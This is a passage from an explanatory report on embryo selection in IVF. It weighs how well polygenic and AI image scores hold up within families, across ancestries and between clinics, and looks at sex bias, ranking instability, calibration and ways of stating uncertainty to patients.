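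Bechor left out schizophrenia and bipolar disorder because the UK Biobank has too few cases, and excluded type 1 diabetes, coeliac disease and Alzheimer's because a few variants with large effects dominate the risk. In *Building Better Scores For Embryo Screening*, Herasight credits Orchid for attempting the test but objects that it covered only six of the twelve diseases Orchid offered. The omitted diseases matter because a score can do worse within families for reasons that are hard to predict from the disease, as happened with Herasight's osteoporosis score, the exception among its own.

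Herasight is harsher about Genomic Prediction, concluding that the company seems to be selling tests that its own data suggest don't work. It cites a 2022 paper in which choosing between siblings on Genomic Prediction's combined health index produced no statistically significant reduction in risk for 11 of 20 diseases. The paper leaves the benefit for those diseases unproven, but it may have had too few affected siblings to detect one.

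Herasight's cognitive score is the most important case for parents who want to select for intelligence. Among strangers in the UK Biobank, people whose scores were one standard deviation apart differed by 0.406 standard deviations on a short reasoning test. Siblings with the same score gap differed by 0.355. With five embryos, the within-family slope gives an expected gain of about 4.4 IQ points, compared with the 4.9 calculated earlier. In a second test, with 736 pairs of American children, the ratio of the within-family slope to the population slope was 0.96, but the interval was wide, from about 0.70 to 1.22.

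The researchers then raise the slope to 0.448 across the two groups to correct for the unreliability of short tests, which brings the gain to about 5.5 points. The correction makes sense in principle because the British test has only 13 questions, so a person's result depends partly on luck, which hides some of the score's relationship with ability. But the correction raises the estimate by a quarter, and a parent who sees only the larger figure should know that it refers to an underlying ability that nobody measured directly.

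Independent replication is limited. Several teams using different scores found little shrinkage for diabetes, coronary disease, breast cancer and prostate cancer, and Kelly and colleagues' results are broadly compatible. These findings support the general claim about these diseases but don't validate a particular company's score. Many of the tests also drew on the same UK Biobank families. Herasight has kept the exact recipe for its cognitive score secret for commercial reasons, so outsiders can't rebuild it, although the company obtained similar results with a score made from public data. The teams also overlap: Alexander Strudwick Young, who developed the method for reconstructing parents, works with Herasight and co-wrote both its disease study and Tan and colleagues' academic one.

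### Inheritance as a natural experiment

A randomised trial is convincing because chance decides who gets the treatment. Chance also decides which of a parent's two copies of each stretch of DNA goes into an egg or sperm. Siblings therefore receive different variants for reasons that have nothing to do with their parents' income, ancestry or diet. If, across thousands of families, the sibling with the higher diabetes score develops diabetes more often, the inherited DNA must be part of the cause.

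The argument from sibling comparisons is strong, and it answers the objection that polygenic scores merely detect privilege or ethnicity. For height, body mass index and type 2 diabetes, most of the signal remains when siblings are compared. The comparison can't identify which variant is responsible, because neighbouring variants are inherited together. This hardly matters for embryo selection, because an embryo that inherits a variant used in the score also inherits its neighbours.

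Unlike participants in a well-run trial, however, siblings influence one another. If parents give extra help to the child who struggles at school, the gap between siblings narrows and the score looks weaker than it is, whereas the gap widens if they give more support to the child who does well. Fletcher, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting polygenic score effects in sibling analysis*, used family data and simulations to show that such influences can bias the estimates in either direction, and concluded that sibling comparisons generally fail to recover the direct effect. That conclusion seems too sweeping for height or diabetes, where one sibling's genes seem unlikely to affect the other much, but the concern is more serious for education.

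A result can also be correct for the families studied but wrong for others. Only families in which a parent has exactly one copy of a variant provide information about its effect. *Causal interpretations of family GWAS in the presence of heterogeneous effects* examines what happens when that effect differs between families. The average effect in the informative families may then not apply to the rest of the population or to a particular couple.

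UK Biobank participants were volunteers born between the 1930s and about 1970. Volunteers for medical research tend to be healthier and better educated than average. Someone with a low score for cognitive ability who still volunteers has probably been fortunate in other ways, which makes the score look less important. This can flatten the slope both among strangers and among siblings. Tan and colleagues found that population effects were too small, relative to direct effects, for ten traits including cognitive performance, and they suspect that selective participation is part of the reason. A ratio near 1 can therefore result from a population slope that is too low. The within-family slope is a better guide to the expected gain than the ratio.

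Rarer diseases may have too few cases for a useful estimate. The UK Biobank records listed in the Orchid guide include 30,507 people with type 2 diabetes but only 1,376 with schizophrenia, and far fewer people with schizophrenia will also have a sibling in the study. Yet couples with schizophrenia in the family are among those who would benefit most from a score that works.

Even a perfectly measured direct effect depends on time and place. *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group* found that accuracy in the UK Biobank can vary with people's age, sex and social position. Some variants raise the risk of lung cancer by making it harder to quit smoking, and a comparison of siblings born in 1950 would show this as a direct effect. But a child born in 2027 who has the same variants and never smokes would not have that added risk.

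## For whom are the scores less accurate?

Most of the sibling studies in the previous section used families of European ancestry, and so did most of the research behind the scores. Around 86% of participants in genome-wide association studies are of European descent, according to *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*. Couples of Nigerian, Indian or Chinese ancestry can buy the same report, but its ranking will usually be less reliable for them. Image scores have a similar weakness, since software that works well in one clinic may do worse in another with different patients or laboratory routines.

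### Why genetic distance matters

Many of the markers in a polygenic score do not affect the disease themselves. They predict it because the people studied usually inherited them together with a nearby variant that does affect it. Geneticists call this linkage disequilibrium. The pattern differs between populations, so a marker that is a good stand-in for the causal variant in Britain may be a poor one in Nigeria. If the marker's correlation with the causal variant is 0.9 in one population and 0.5 in another, the marker explains 81% as much variance as the causal variant in the first population and 25% as much in the second.

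Neighbouring variants hardly mattered in the comparison of siblings, but they matter when a couple's ancestry differs from that of the people whose data were used to build the score. The DNA that the couple's embryo inherits along with a marker may not include the causal variant.

Variant frequencies also differ between populations. A variant with frequency p contributes to the differences between people in proportion to 2p(1−p), which is 0.48 at a frequency of 40% but only about 0.10 at 5%. The same variant can therefore contribute much less to the differences between people in one population than in another. A European study can also easily miss a variant that is common in West Africa but rare in Europe.

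Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores* that differences in linkage and variant frequency together explain 70–80% of the loss of accuracy when European scores are used in people of African ancestry, for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes. Some of the remaining loss may arise because a variant's effect depends on diet or other conditions that differ between populations.

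Studying more people of other ancestries is the obvious remedy, but "African" is a very broad category. *KidneyGenAfrica multi-cohort Genome-wide association study and polygenic prediction of kidney function* tested several scores in a single African cohort. A score from southern African data explained 0.11% of the variance in kidney function, while one from eastern African data explained almost none. These figures are so small that the ranking of the scores may be partly due to chance, but they show that African data are still far from supporting a useful score for this trait.

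### A gradient without borders

Companies and researchers often report accuracy for broad groups such as "European" or "East Asian". In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) instead measured each person's genetic distance from the people used to build the scores. They trained scores for 84 traits on 371,018 white British participants in the UK Biobank and applied them to nearly 37,000 patients in Los Angeles. Estimated accuracy fell steadily as genetic distance increased, and the correlation between the two averaged −0.95 across the traits.

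Accuracy also declined within the European group. Among patients of European ancestry, it was 14% lower in the most distant tenth than in the closest tenth. The most distant Europeans had about the same accuracy as the closest tenth of Hispanic Latino patients. About 6% of all the patients didn't fit any of the standard groups, so a table of accuracy by group would not have included a figure for them.

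Ding and colleagues assumed that variants have the same effects in everyone, so their estimates are upper limits. But researchers have also found that accuracy falls with genetic distance by comparing predictions with people's actual behaviour. In *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use*, the accuracy of a European score for starting to smoke had a correlation of −0.96 with genetic distance. For a score built from African-ancestry data, the correlation was −0.33.

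The loss of accuracy also depends on the trait. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* found a large loss for height, which depends on very many variants, but almost none for HDL cholesterol in people of South Asian ancestry. For heart disease, *Advances and Applications of Polygenic Scores for Coronary Artery Disease* reports that current scores are associated with risk across ancestries but predict it less well in non-Europeans. A company therefore can't assume the same loss for every disease in its report.

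### What a lower R² costs a couple

The expected gain is proportional to the square root of R². If R² is half as large for a couple as for the people in the company's validation study, the couple's expected gain is about 71% of the advertised one (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). The table applies this to the earlier example of choosing the top-scored of five embryos for IQ, where the advertised gain was 4.9 points.

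| R² as a share of the advertised figure | Share of the gain that remains | IQ gain with five embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 93% | 4.6 points |
| 50% | 71% | 3.5 points |
| 25% | 50% | 2.5 points |

The top row corresponds to the 14% loss of accuracy among the most distant Europeans in Los Angeles. The bottom row is close to the result of a simulation by Ding and colleagues, in which scores were about a quarter as accurate for the most distant tenth of UK Biobank participants, all of Nigerian or Caribbean ancestry, as for the closest tenth.

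In the earlier type 2 diabetes example, choosing the lowest-scored of five embryos cut the risk from 19.9% to 10.4%. With half the R², the same choice would cut the risk only to 13.0%, a relative reduction of 35% instead of 48%.

The absolute reduction may shrink less if the disease is more common in the couple's population. With a starting risk of 30% and the halved R², selection would lower the risk to 21.1%, a fall of 8.9 percentage points, almost as large as the 9.5 points in the original example. A less accurate score can still be worth having, but the couple needs both the R² and the disease risk for people like them to judge whether it is.

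### Mixed ancestry and shifted averages

Couples with different ancestries are harder to advise because the score may work well on one parent's chromosomes and badly on the other's. Suppose it performs as advertised for one parent's ancestry but has only a quarter of the R² for the other's, which halves the expected gain. If each parent contributes equally to the spread of scores among the embryos, the couple's expected gain is midway between the two, at 75% of the advertised figure. A company that put this couple in a single ancestry group would tell them either 100% or 50%.

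Many parents have mixed ancestry, and for them the score's accuracy varies from one stretch of DNA to the next. Ding and colleagues note that scores are less accurate for African Americans with a large share of African ancestry than the average for African Americans suggests.

A reported lifetime risk can also be wrong if the embryo's ancestry differs from the reference group's. Companies calculate the risk by comparing the embryo's score with the group's average, and average scores vary with ancestry, often for reasons unrelated to the disease. Ding and colleagues found that scores rose or fell with genetic distance for 82 of their 84 traits. For 30 traits, the score moved in the opposite direction from the trait.

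If a disease affects 10% of people and a score has an R² of 0.10, an embryo with an average score for its ancestry has a risk of about 9%. If people of that ancestry score one standard deviation higher than Europeans on average but don't get the disease more often, a company that uses a European reference group will report the risk as about 15%. The company will also overstate the risk of the couple's other embryos, so the ranking can still be correct even though every percentage is too high.

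Even the ranking can be less accurate if one parent has mixed ancestry. Some embryos will inherit slightly more DNA from one side of that parent's family, which will raise or lower their scores whether or not it changes their risk. The effect is probably small, because siblings' shares of that DNA usually differ by only a few percentage points.

### What companies offer customers of other ancestries

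Herasight makes the most detailed claim about accuracy across ancestries. Moore and colleagues adjusted its 17 disease scores for ancestry and report better performance than earlier methods, especially in African and East Asian populations. They credit the improvement to a method that uses biological information about more than seven million variants to favour those likely to affect disease directly. This is sensible because a causal variant remains useful when linkage patterns differ between populations. However, improvement over earlier methods does not show that the scores are as accurate in these populations as in Europeans, and the evidence comes from researchers linked to the company.

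They also estimate that when both parents have type 2 diabetes, choosing among ten embryos would lower the child's risk by 12–20 percentage points, with similar relative reductions across ancestries. Couples should ask how similar those reductions are. Halving R² cut the relative reduction by more than a quarter in the five-embryo example above, so either the score keeps most of its accuracy across ancestries or some of the reductions described as "similar" differ considerably.

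The companies' online calculators also differ in how they handle ancestry. According to Klausner and colleagues, Herasight's calculator lets customers enter their ancestry and adjusts the disease's prevalence and heritability, while Genomic Prediction's covers only people of European ancestry in Britain. They describe options for family history in Orchid's calculator, but none for ancestry. Their own calculator, *PEStimate*, can lower R² for several populations, although most of its built-in disease figures come from European studies.

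These adjustments rely mainly on data from unrelated adults. Little is known about whether the scores also lose accuracy when comparing siblings in non-European families. This gap in knowledge will affect more customers as Nucleus expands into India and the Middle East.

### Image scores from clinic to clinic

*Comparing performance between clinics of an embryo evaluation algorithm* (Johansen, Parner and colleagues, 2023) tested the first version of iDAScore on 4,805 transfers at four clinics. None of these embryos were in its training data. The AUC ranged from 0.58 at one clinic to 0.69 at another. Several of the researchers worked for Vitrolife.

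Age was an obvious possible explanation, since the patients' median age ranged from 32 to 40 across the clinics. The researchers weighted the embryos so that every clinic effectively had the same mix of ages. The AUCs then ranged from 0.60 to 0.71, and the variance between clinics fell by only 16%. One clinic remained well below the others. It had supplied 1,662 embryos, so a small sample probably isn't the reason. The clinics also differed in how they fertilised eggs and how often they froze embryos. Any of these differences, or others that nobody recorded, could be responsible.

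In the 22-clinic test of iDAScore's second version, Lassen and colleagues found that the software's AUC at one clinic was 0.516, barely better than guessing. That clinic was the only one that used PGT-A routinely, so it transferred only euploid embryos. The software still distinguished the clinic's euploid embryos from its aneuploid ones, with an AUC of 0.68. The low AUC among transferred embryos is consistent with the weak result for PGT-A cycles in Valencia.

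AIVF's model did better than one might expect at clinics that had supplied none of its training data. *Application of a methodological framework for the development and multicenter validation* used data from ten clinics in nine countries, and three of the clinics had supplied training data. The AUC given earlier for transferred embryos, 0.63 (95% interval 0.60–0.67), came from those three. At the other seven it was 0.66 (0.63–0.69). But that figure pools all seven clinics, so it doesn't show how accurate the model is at the one clinic a patient attends. Accuracy could vary among the seven over a range like the one Johansen and colleagues found.

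The incubators studied have varied much less than the clinics. Lassen and colleagues, Bori and colleagues and the AIVF researchers all used embryos grown in Vitrolife's EmbryoScope incubators. Another manufacturer's incubator may produce images with different lighting, focus or magnification, which can affect a network's scores. Good results with one make of incubator are therefore only weak evidence that the scores will be accurate with another.

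### Patient age and embryo day

Image scores seem to separate successes from failures best in the oldest patients. The table compares the Valencia clinic with a Tokyo clinic studied in *Correlation between an annotation-free embryo scoring system based on deep learning* (Ueno, Berntsen and colleagues, 2022). The Valencia figures also draw on treatment details, so the trend within each column is more informative than the difference between columns.

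| Patient's age | Valencia, AUC for live birth | Tokyo, AUC for live birth |
|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 35–37 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 38–40 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Over 40 | 0.89 | 0.69 at 41–42, 0.77 at 43 and over |

The 0.89 comes from only 84 embryos, so it is much less certain than the others. Lassen and colleagues also found significantly higher AUCs for patients over 39. Bori and colleagues suggest that this is because older patients have more aneuploid embryos, which tend to get lower scores.

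Older patients also have the fewest embryos to choose from. In the Tokyo study, where the average age was 39, 2,076 of the 3,010 patients had only one frozen blastocyst.

Accuracy also varies with the day of transfer. Lassen and colleagues report AUCs of 0.67 on day 2, 0.62 on day 3 and 0.71 from day 5 onwards. On day 3, the software did no better than KIDScore D3, an older scoring system based on when the cells divide (0.608 against 0.610). A clinic that transfers embryos on day 3 shouldn't quote the blastocyst figure of 0.71 to its patients.

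### Do the scores favour male embryos?

*Assessing Sex-Based Disparities in Embryo Selection Algorithms* (Popa, He and colleagues, 2023) compared scores for 1,411 embryos whose sex was known from PGT-A. Male embryos tended to get higher grades from embryologists (P < 0.00001) and higher scores from KIDScore D3 (P = 0.018). Fairtility's CHLOE, which uses deep learning, showed no significant difference (P = 0.21). Popa and colleagues describe the differences as marginal, with a large overlap between the sexes. A conference abstract on the same number of embryos, *Embryo selection algorithms, including manual morphological grading and AI-based algorithms* (2024), concluded that AI models favour male embryos. That conclusion is too broad, because only one of the two automated systems favoured them and the evidence was strongest for human grading.

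A later preprint from the project, *Embryo selection tools in IVF can favour XY embryos*, found the same pattern in 1,334 embryos and presents CHLOE as proof that software can avoid the bias. Other deep-learning software may not avoid it. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Ability of an Objective and Time-Saving Blastocyst Scoring Model*, applied iDAScore to 6,291 past transfers in Wuhan. Among single births, 61.2% of babies were boys in the highest-scoring group and 48.2% in the lowest. Ueno and colleagues found a similar but weaker trend in Tokyo, from 52.2% in the highest-scoring group to 43.7% in the lowest. It was not statistically significant, and the lowest group contained only 71 babies.

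Two smaller studies found no difference between male and female embryos. *Is there a relationship between morphokinetic parameters and neonatal sex* (2023) compared 87 boys and 100 girls and found similar KIDScores and timing of cell divisions. Torra-Massana, Miguel-Escalada and Vassena, in *No difference in morphokinetics between male and female preimplantation embryos from ART*, studied 175 embryos from donated eggs. A study of 187 babies can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so these results don't rule out a small bias.

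A biological explanation is plausible. Female embryos have two X chromosomes and shut one down in each cell. In The Persistent's *IVF might be making more boys*, Helen O'Neill, one of the researchers on the original study, says this extra work may slow female embryos slightly. Grading systems reward fast development and a good trophectoderm, so they would give male embryos higher scores. A network could learn the same preference without any information about sex, although the images do contain such information. Scimex's *Can AI predict an embryo's sex before we can?* describes a 2026 study in which AI trained on more than 500 videos predicted an embryo's sex after three days.

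A higher average score for male embryos could be accurate if they implant more often. The right test is whether female embryos succeed more often than male embryos with the same score, which would mean that the software underrates female embryos. Birth records aren't enough for this test because they don't include the sex of embryos that failed to implant. Clinics would need to use transfers of embryos whose sex they already know from PGT-A.

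The effect on a whole population would be small. If the bias raised the share of boys among IVF babies by three percentage points in a country where IVF accounts for 8.5% of births, the national share would rise by about a quarter of a point. For a couple, the bias could lead the clinic to transfer a male embryo before an equally promising female one.

### What sellers would need to publish

A seller of polygenic scores should publish R² for each disease at several genetic distances from the people used to build the score, with the number of cases behind each figure. A single figure for "Asian" customers would cover both people of Indian ancestry and people of Chinese ancestry, for whom the same score may perform very differently. Customers who receive percentages also need evidence that those percentages are calibrated for their ancestry. Mixed-ancestry couples need to know how the company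 calculated their figures and whether anyone has tested that method on people like them.

Sellers of image scores should report the AUC on transferred embryos separately by clinic, incubator model, age of the egg and day of transfer, and for PGT-A cycles. They should also compare the success rates of male and female embryos with equal scores. Chang advises clinics to judge each product against their own patients, but few clinics can do this quickly. Even with 962 outcomes from the seven new clinics, the AUC in the AIVF study had a margin of error of about 0.035 either way. A clinic with 250 transfers would have a margin of about 0.07, so a result of 0.64 would be compatible with both the best and the worst of the four clinics that Johansen and colleagues compared.

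## How can the uncertainty of one ranking be measured?

A clinic with hundreds of its own outcomes can learn how accurate a score is on average, but a patient with five embryos needs to know how far to trust one ranking. She can't learn this from her own results, because she may see the outcome of only one or two transfers. Any estimate of the ranking's uncertainty has to come from other people's outcomes, or from checking how much the ranking changes when someone repeats the calculation differently.

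### Four sources of doubt

| Source of doubt | Example | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in the outcome | An embryo with a true 40% chance of birth fails | Nothing, once the 40% is correct |
| Error in the model's weights | A study of too few people misjudges a variant's effect | More people or transfers in the training data |
| Error in reading the embryo | A few cells yield patchy DNA, or a photograph is out of focus | Better sequencing, the parents' DNA, more images |
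| Patients unlike those studied | A clinic uses a different incubator | Data from patients and clinics like hers |

More data of the same kind reduces only the error in a polygenic score's weights. Doubling the number of British volunteers in the study behind the score does little to improve its accuracy for a couple whose ancestry the study barely covered, and it does not correct errors in reading an embryo's genome.

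Errors in reading an embryo's DNA matter mainly when two embryos have nearly equal scores. Herasight's scores for the two embryos with sparse DNA data were off by 0.16 standard deviations on average. Errors of that size would reverse the order of roughly 9% of sibling pairs, though this estimate rests on only two embryos. Embryologists' rankings can also change with the type of image they use. In *Embryo ranking agreement between embryologists and artificial intelligence algorithms* (2023), embryologists ranked the same embryos once from a single photograph and once from a full time-lapse video, and their first choice was the same in 71.7% of cases.

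### How often the higher-scored sibling comes out higher

For a trait such as IQ, the uncertainty about two embryos comes down to one probability. Take a score with an R² of 0.16 that keeps its full accuracy within families, and a correlation of 0.45 between siblings' IQs. Setting the population variance of IQ to 1:

1. The score accounts for 0.16 of the variance among strangers. Embryos from the same parents have half as much variance in their scores, which leaves 0.08.
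2. Siblings have 45% of the variance in IQ in common, so 0.55 remains within families.
3. The correlation between the siblings' difference in score and their difference in IQ is ρ = √(0.08/0.55) = 0.38.
4. If both differences follow a normal distribution, they point the same way with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π = 0.5 + 0.39/3.14 = 0.62.

The higher-scored of two siblings therefore has the higher IQ about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Under the same model, the top-scored of five embryos would have the highest IQ about 35% of the time, and the lowest-scored would have it about 9% of the time.

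The 62% is an average over all pairs. A couple who know the predicted gap between their own two embryos can be more specific:

| Predicted gap | Chance that the higher-scored sibling has the higher IQ |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 53% |
| 5 points | 63% |
| 10 points | 75% |
| 15 points | 85% |

Better data could raise the average, but not to 100%. If genes account for 60% of the variance in IQ, the low end of the range that Karavani and colleagues assumed, even a perfect genetic score would order only about 76% of sibling pairs correctly.

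The same reasoning applies to pregnancy. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives two blastocysts a 45% and a 40% chance. The first would succeed and the second fail in 27% of cases (0.45 × 0.60), and the reverse would happen in 22% (0.55 × 0.40). In the remaining 51%, both would succeed or both would fail. When only one would succeed, it is the higher-scored one 55% of the time.

### Retraining the same network

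These probabilities treat the score as fixed, but training the same network again might produce a different ranking. Training starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and there is no biological reason to prefer one seed over another.

*Stability and reliability of artificial intelligence models in embryo selection for in vitro fertilization* compared 50 copies of one image model, trained identically except for the seed. The copies ranked the embryos of 92 patients from Massachusetts General Hospital and 49 from Cornell, all with several embryos to choose from. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine's journal podcast, *Fertility and Sterility On Air* (2026), discussed the results. The copies had similar overall accuracy but ranked the embryos very differently. Their Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings,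 was about 0.3. With 50 copies, that corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.29 between any two. Two copies would put a given pair of embryos in the same order only about 60% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was harmless, since it makes little difference which of two equally good embryos comes first. But in 15–17% of cases the model's first choice was a poorly developed embryo even though a good blastocyst was available, and a near-tie can't explain that error. Some of those embryos had stopped growing before they became blastocysts. The podcast's hosts point out that an embryologist would notice and refuse to transfer them.

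The hosts thought the harm was probably small, because patients usually transfer their good embryos one after another. Kurt Barnhart, the journal's editor-in-chief, compared such software to a "very, very expensive placebo". A wrong first choice can still lead to a failed transfer.

A clinic would not see this instability in daily use because it buys one finished copy, which can give the same image the same score every time. That consistency does not show whether another equally accurate copy would have recommended a different embryo.

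### Different algorithms, same embryos

The 2023 comparison of rankings tested eight AI algorithms, which the podcast describes as commercially available. The algorithms and five embryologists all ranked the embryos from 100 cycles at Weill Cornell Medicine, and each cycle had at least eight embryos. The researchers measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ. The share of embryo pairs that two rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

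| Who is compared | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Embryologists with one another | 0.70 | 85% |
| Embryologists with algorithms | 0.53 | about 77% |
| Algorithms with one another | 0.47 | about 74% |

Six of the algorithms agreed on the best embryo 40.3% of the time, and the embryologists agreed 59.5% of the time. Random choice would produce agreement 12.5% of the time. The other two algorithms agreed with the six, with the embryologists and with each other about as often as random rankings would.

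*Embryo ranking agreement between embryologists and artificial intelligence algorithms* found that which of a patient's embryos is ranked "best" often depends on which product her clinic bought. Agreement was lower when her embryos were of similar quality, which is when she would most want the software to decide. The study measured agreement, so it can't show which ranking would have produced more babies. Even embryologists who agree may be wrong, because those who learned the same grading scheme may share its mistakes.

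Models with low accuracy can often disagree. Suppose two models each pick the right embryo in 65% of the pairs where only one would succeed, and their errors are independent. They are both right in 42% of those pairs and both wrong in 12%, so they agree in just under 55%. Software and embryologists in the paired-photograph study agreed far more often than that. Wygocki and colleagues report a κ of 0.56 for the embryologists' agreement with one another, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A second opinion based on the same photograph therefore adds less information than it seems to.

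A low AI score may be a weak predictor of pregnancy when embryologists judge the embryo to be good. EMJ's *AI in Embryology Expanding Beyond Embryo Selection* (2026) reports a pregnancy rate of 42.8% for embryos that looked good to embryologists but scored low with AI, compared with 46% for the unit overall.

Models can also agree while relying on different parts of an image. *Investigating discrepancies in accuracy, agreement and interpretability for single-frame embryo classification tasks* (Kakulavarapu, 2026) compared two networks that identified an embryo's stage of development from 245 photographs. Heat maps of the regions each network relied on overlapped weakly, and least for blastocysts, which the networks classified perfectly. Identifying a stage is much easier than ranking blastocysts, but two networks that rely on different parts of an image may stop agreeing when the lighting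 or magnification changes.

### Two polygenic scores for one disease

Polygenic scores can disagree in the same way. For example, Tan and colleagues' two education scores would be about equally useful for ranking embryos but could still rank different embryos first.

The likely amount of disagreement depends on how accurate the scores are. Suppose common variants account for 40% of the variance in liability to a disease, and two companies each have a score with an R² of 0.10. If the companies used entirely separate studies with independent errors, their scores would have a correlation of only 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. Two scores with correlation r put a pair of siblings in opposite orders with probability arccos(r)/π:

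| Correlation between the scores | Sibling pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.70 | 25% |
| 0.50 | 33% |
| 0.25 | 42% |

Real scores often draw on some of the same large studies, so they correlate more strongly and share errors. Agreement between two companies is therefore not independent confirmation.

Two scores that disagree can still be useful together. In the example with a correlation of 0.25, averaging them would raise the R² from 0.10 to 0.16, because their separate errors partly cancel. A couple with conflicting reports would do better to combine the scores than to pick the one they prefer, provided both are about equally accurate for people like them.

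### Checking and correcting the percentages

A calibration curve tests whether a model's predicted probabilities are right on average. A researcher takes embryo transfers that were not used to train the model, groups them by predicted probability of success, and plots each group's average predicted probability against the share of its transfers that succeeded. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal.

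Two numbers summarise the curve. They use log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which turn a probability into a number with no upper or lower limit:

log-odds of the actual chance = α + β × log-odds of the stated chance

The slope β should be 1. If it is below 1, the model exaggerates the differences between embryos. With α = 0 and β = 0.5, embryos with predicted chances of 70% and 30% have actual chances of about 60% and 40%, so the real gap is half the predicted one. The intercept α, which researchers estimate with the slope fixed at 1, should be 0. At a clinic where α is −0.4, an embryo with a predicted chance of 50% has an actual chance of about 40%.

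A clinic can recalibrate a model by estimating α and β from its own transfers and using them to correct the stated probabilities. Shahzad, Khan and colleagues describe British models that underestimated later birth rates until researchers recalibrated them (*Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, 2026). Shahzad, Khan and colleagues advise testing a model on at least 100, and preferably 200, of the events it predicts. At a birth rate of 30% per transfer, a clinic would need about 330 transfers to observe 100 births and about 670 to observe 200.

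Recalibration fixes the percentages but not the order. With any positive slope, the embryo that came first still comes first.

A good overall slope can also hide errors within a cohort. A model might understate the differences between patients and exaggerate those between one patient's embryos, and the two errors could cancel out. Estimating the slope among embryos or siblings from the same family avoids this problem. For polygenic scores, the within-family ratio δ/β provides this estimate.

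One patient's result can't show whether a model is well calibrated. If a model gives her embryo a 70% chance of success, the transfer has a 30% chance of failing even if the model is right. If the true chance of success were 50%, it would have a 50% chance of failing, so a single failure is only weak evidence that the model was wrong.

Calibration also tends to get worse in new settings. The closest evidence comes from software that recognises standard views in pregnancy scans. Lundström-Imanov and Günalp (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification*, found that the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 8 percentage points on familiar data and 17 when conditions changed, for example when the scans came from another manufacturer's scanner. Only 19 of the 78 studies they reviewed reported calibration.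 An expert can check whether a scan is labelled correctly, but can rarely check an estimate of an embryo's chance of becoming a baby.

### Ensembles and intervals

An ensemble reduces the arbitrary effect of the random seed. The developer trains several copies of a model, has each one score every embryo, and averages the scores. The spread among the copies' scores shows how much the ranking depends on the details of training.

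Averaging several copies takes little effort and makes the results much more stable. If two copies have a correlation of 0.29, as in the 50-copy study, the average of ten copies would have a correlation of about 0.8 with the average of another ten. But all the copies learn from the same patients and the same imperfect labels, so they can all agree and still be wrong.

The spread is also easy to misread. If nine copies out of ten rank embryo A above embryo B, that doesn't mean A has a 90% chance of being the better choice. The copies might also estimate A's chance of birth at 42% and B's at 40%. With a gap that small, transferring A first would barely change the chance of a birth from the first transfer, even if the order is correct.

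Geneticists can measure the uncertainty in a polygenic score similarly. They generate perhaps a thousand sets of weights that fit the original data reasonably well, rather than using only the best estimate of each weight. They score each embryo with every set and take the middle 95% of its scores as an interval. If embryo A outscores embryo B with 800 of the sets, the evidence that A has a genetic advantage is fairly good.

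The order of two embryos can be clear even when the intervals around their scores overlap. Siblings inherit many of the same variants, and an error in the weight of a shared variant moves both scores equally. A company should therefore calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores, which can be narrower than their separate intervals suggest.

An interval for the score is still much narrower than one for the child's outcome, so a report that gave only the interval for the score would leave out most of the uncertainty about the child. In the IQ example, suppose A's predicted IQ is 5 points above B's. The 95% interval for the real difference runs from about 24 points in B's favour to 34 in A's. Without any score, it would extend about 31 points in either direction. The score shifts the interval by 5 points and narrows it by only about 7%.

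### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate, such as 90%. For a transfer, it works as follows:

1. The developer sets aside past transfers that the model has not seen.
2. For each one, the developer calculates an error: 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
3. The developer finds a cut-off that at least 90% of these errors do not exceed.
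4. For a new embryo, the set includes every outcome whose error would be at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated and gave 40% of past embryos a 20% chance of birth and the other 60% a 40% chance. When an embryo given a 20% chance results in a birth, the error is 0.8, and this happens in 8% of transfers. Every other error is 0.6 or less, so with enough past transfers the cut-off is 0.6.

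For a new embryo with a 20% chance of birth, a birth would have an error of 0.8, so the set contains only "no birth". For an embryo with a 40% chance, the set contains both "birth" and "no birth". That set can't be wrong, but it doesn't tell the patient which outcome to expect. If all five of her embryos have chances near 40%, they all get this same set, so the sets don't rank them.

The guarantee also holds only on average. The sets in this example are right 92% of the time overall, but only 80% of the time for embryos with a 20% chance of birth. A patient with one of these embryos might reasonably take "no birth, 90% coverage" to mean that her chance is at most 10%, when it is 20%. The guarantee can fail at a new clinic, because the method assumes that new cases resemble the earlier ones.

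A developer could instead build a set of embryos that contains the best one at a stated rate, such as 90%. In the IQ example with five embryos, a set without the lowest-scored embryo would contain the highest-IQ one about 91% of the time, so the developer could rule out one embryo at the 90% rate.

### What studies of live-birth models report

Shahzad and colleagues, whose search ran to October 2026, reviewed 48 studies of machine-learning models that predict live birth from clinical records. None quantified the uncertainty of an individual prediction. Twenty-eight reported calibration in some form, but only four gave the calibration slope, and none checked calibration within subgroups of patients.

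The reviewers excluded models that use images, and most of the models they included predict a patient's chance of success instead of ranking her embryos. The results are relevant because a clinic may combine such a prediction with an embryo score. The average AUC was 0.756 among models tested on data from a later period or another centre. The reviewers estimate that a similar model in a new setting could have an AUC from 0.546 to 0.889, so the published average is a poor guide to what a particular clinic should expect.

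Some research teams also damaged their models' calibration during development. Failures outnumber births, so the teams removed failures or added artificial births to bring the two groups closer in size. If births make up 25% of real cases but 50% of the training data, the model will overstate the odds of birth threefold. A patient with a true chance of 25% would then see a prediction of 50%, and one with a true chance of 40% would see 67%. The ranking and the AUC might be unaffected. Recalibrating on unaltered data would correct the error, but four of the teams that added artificial cases did not do so.

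## How should a report put the uncertainty to patients?

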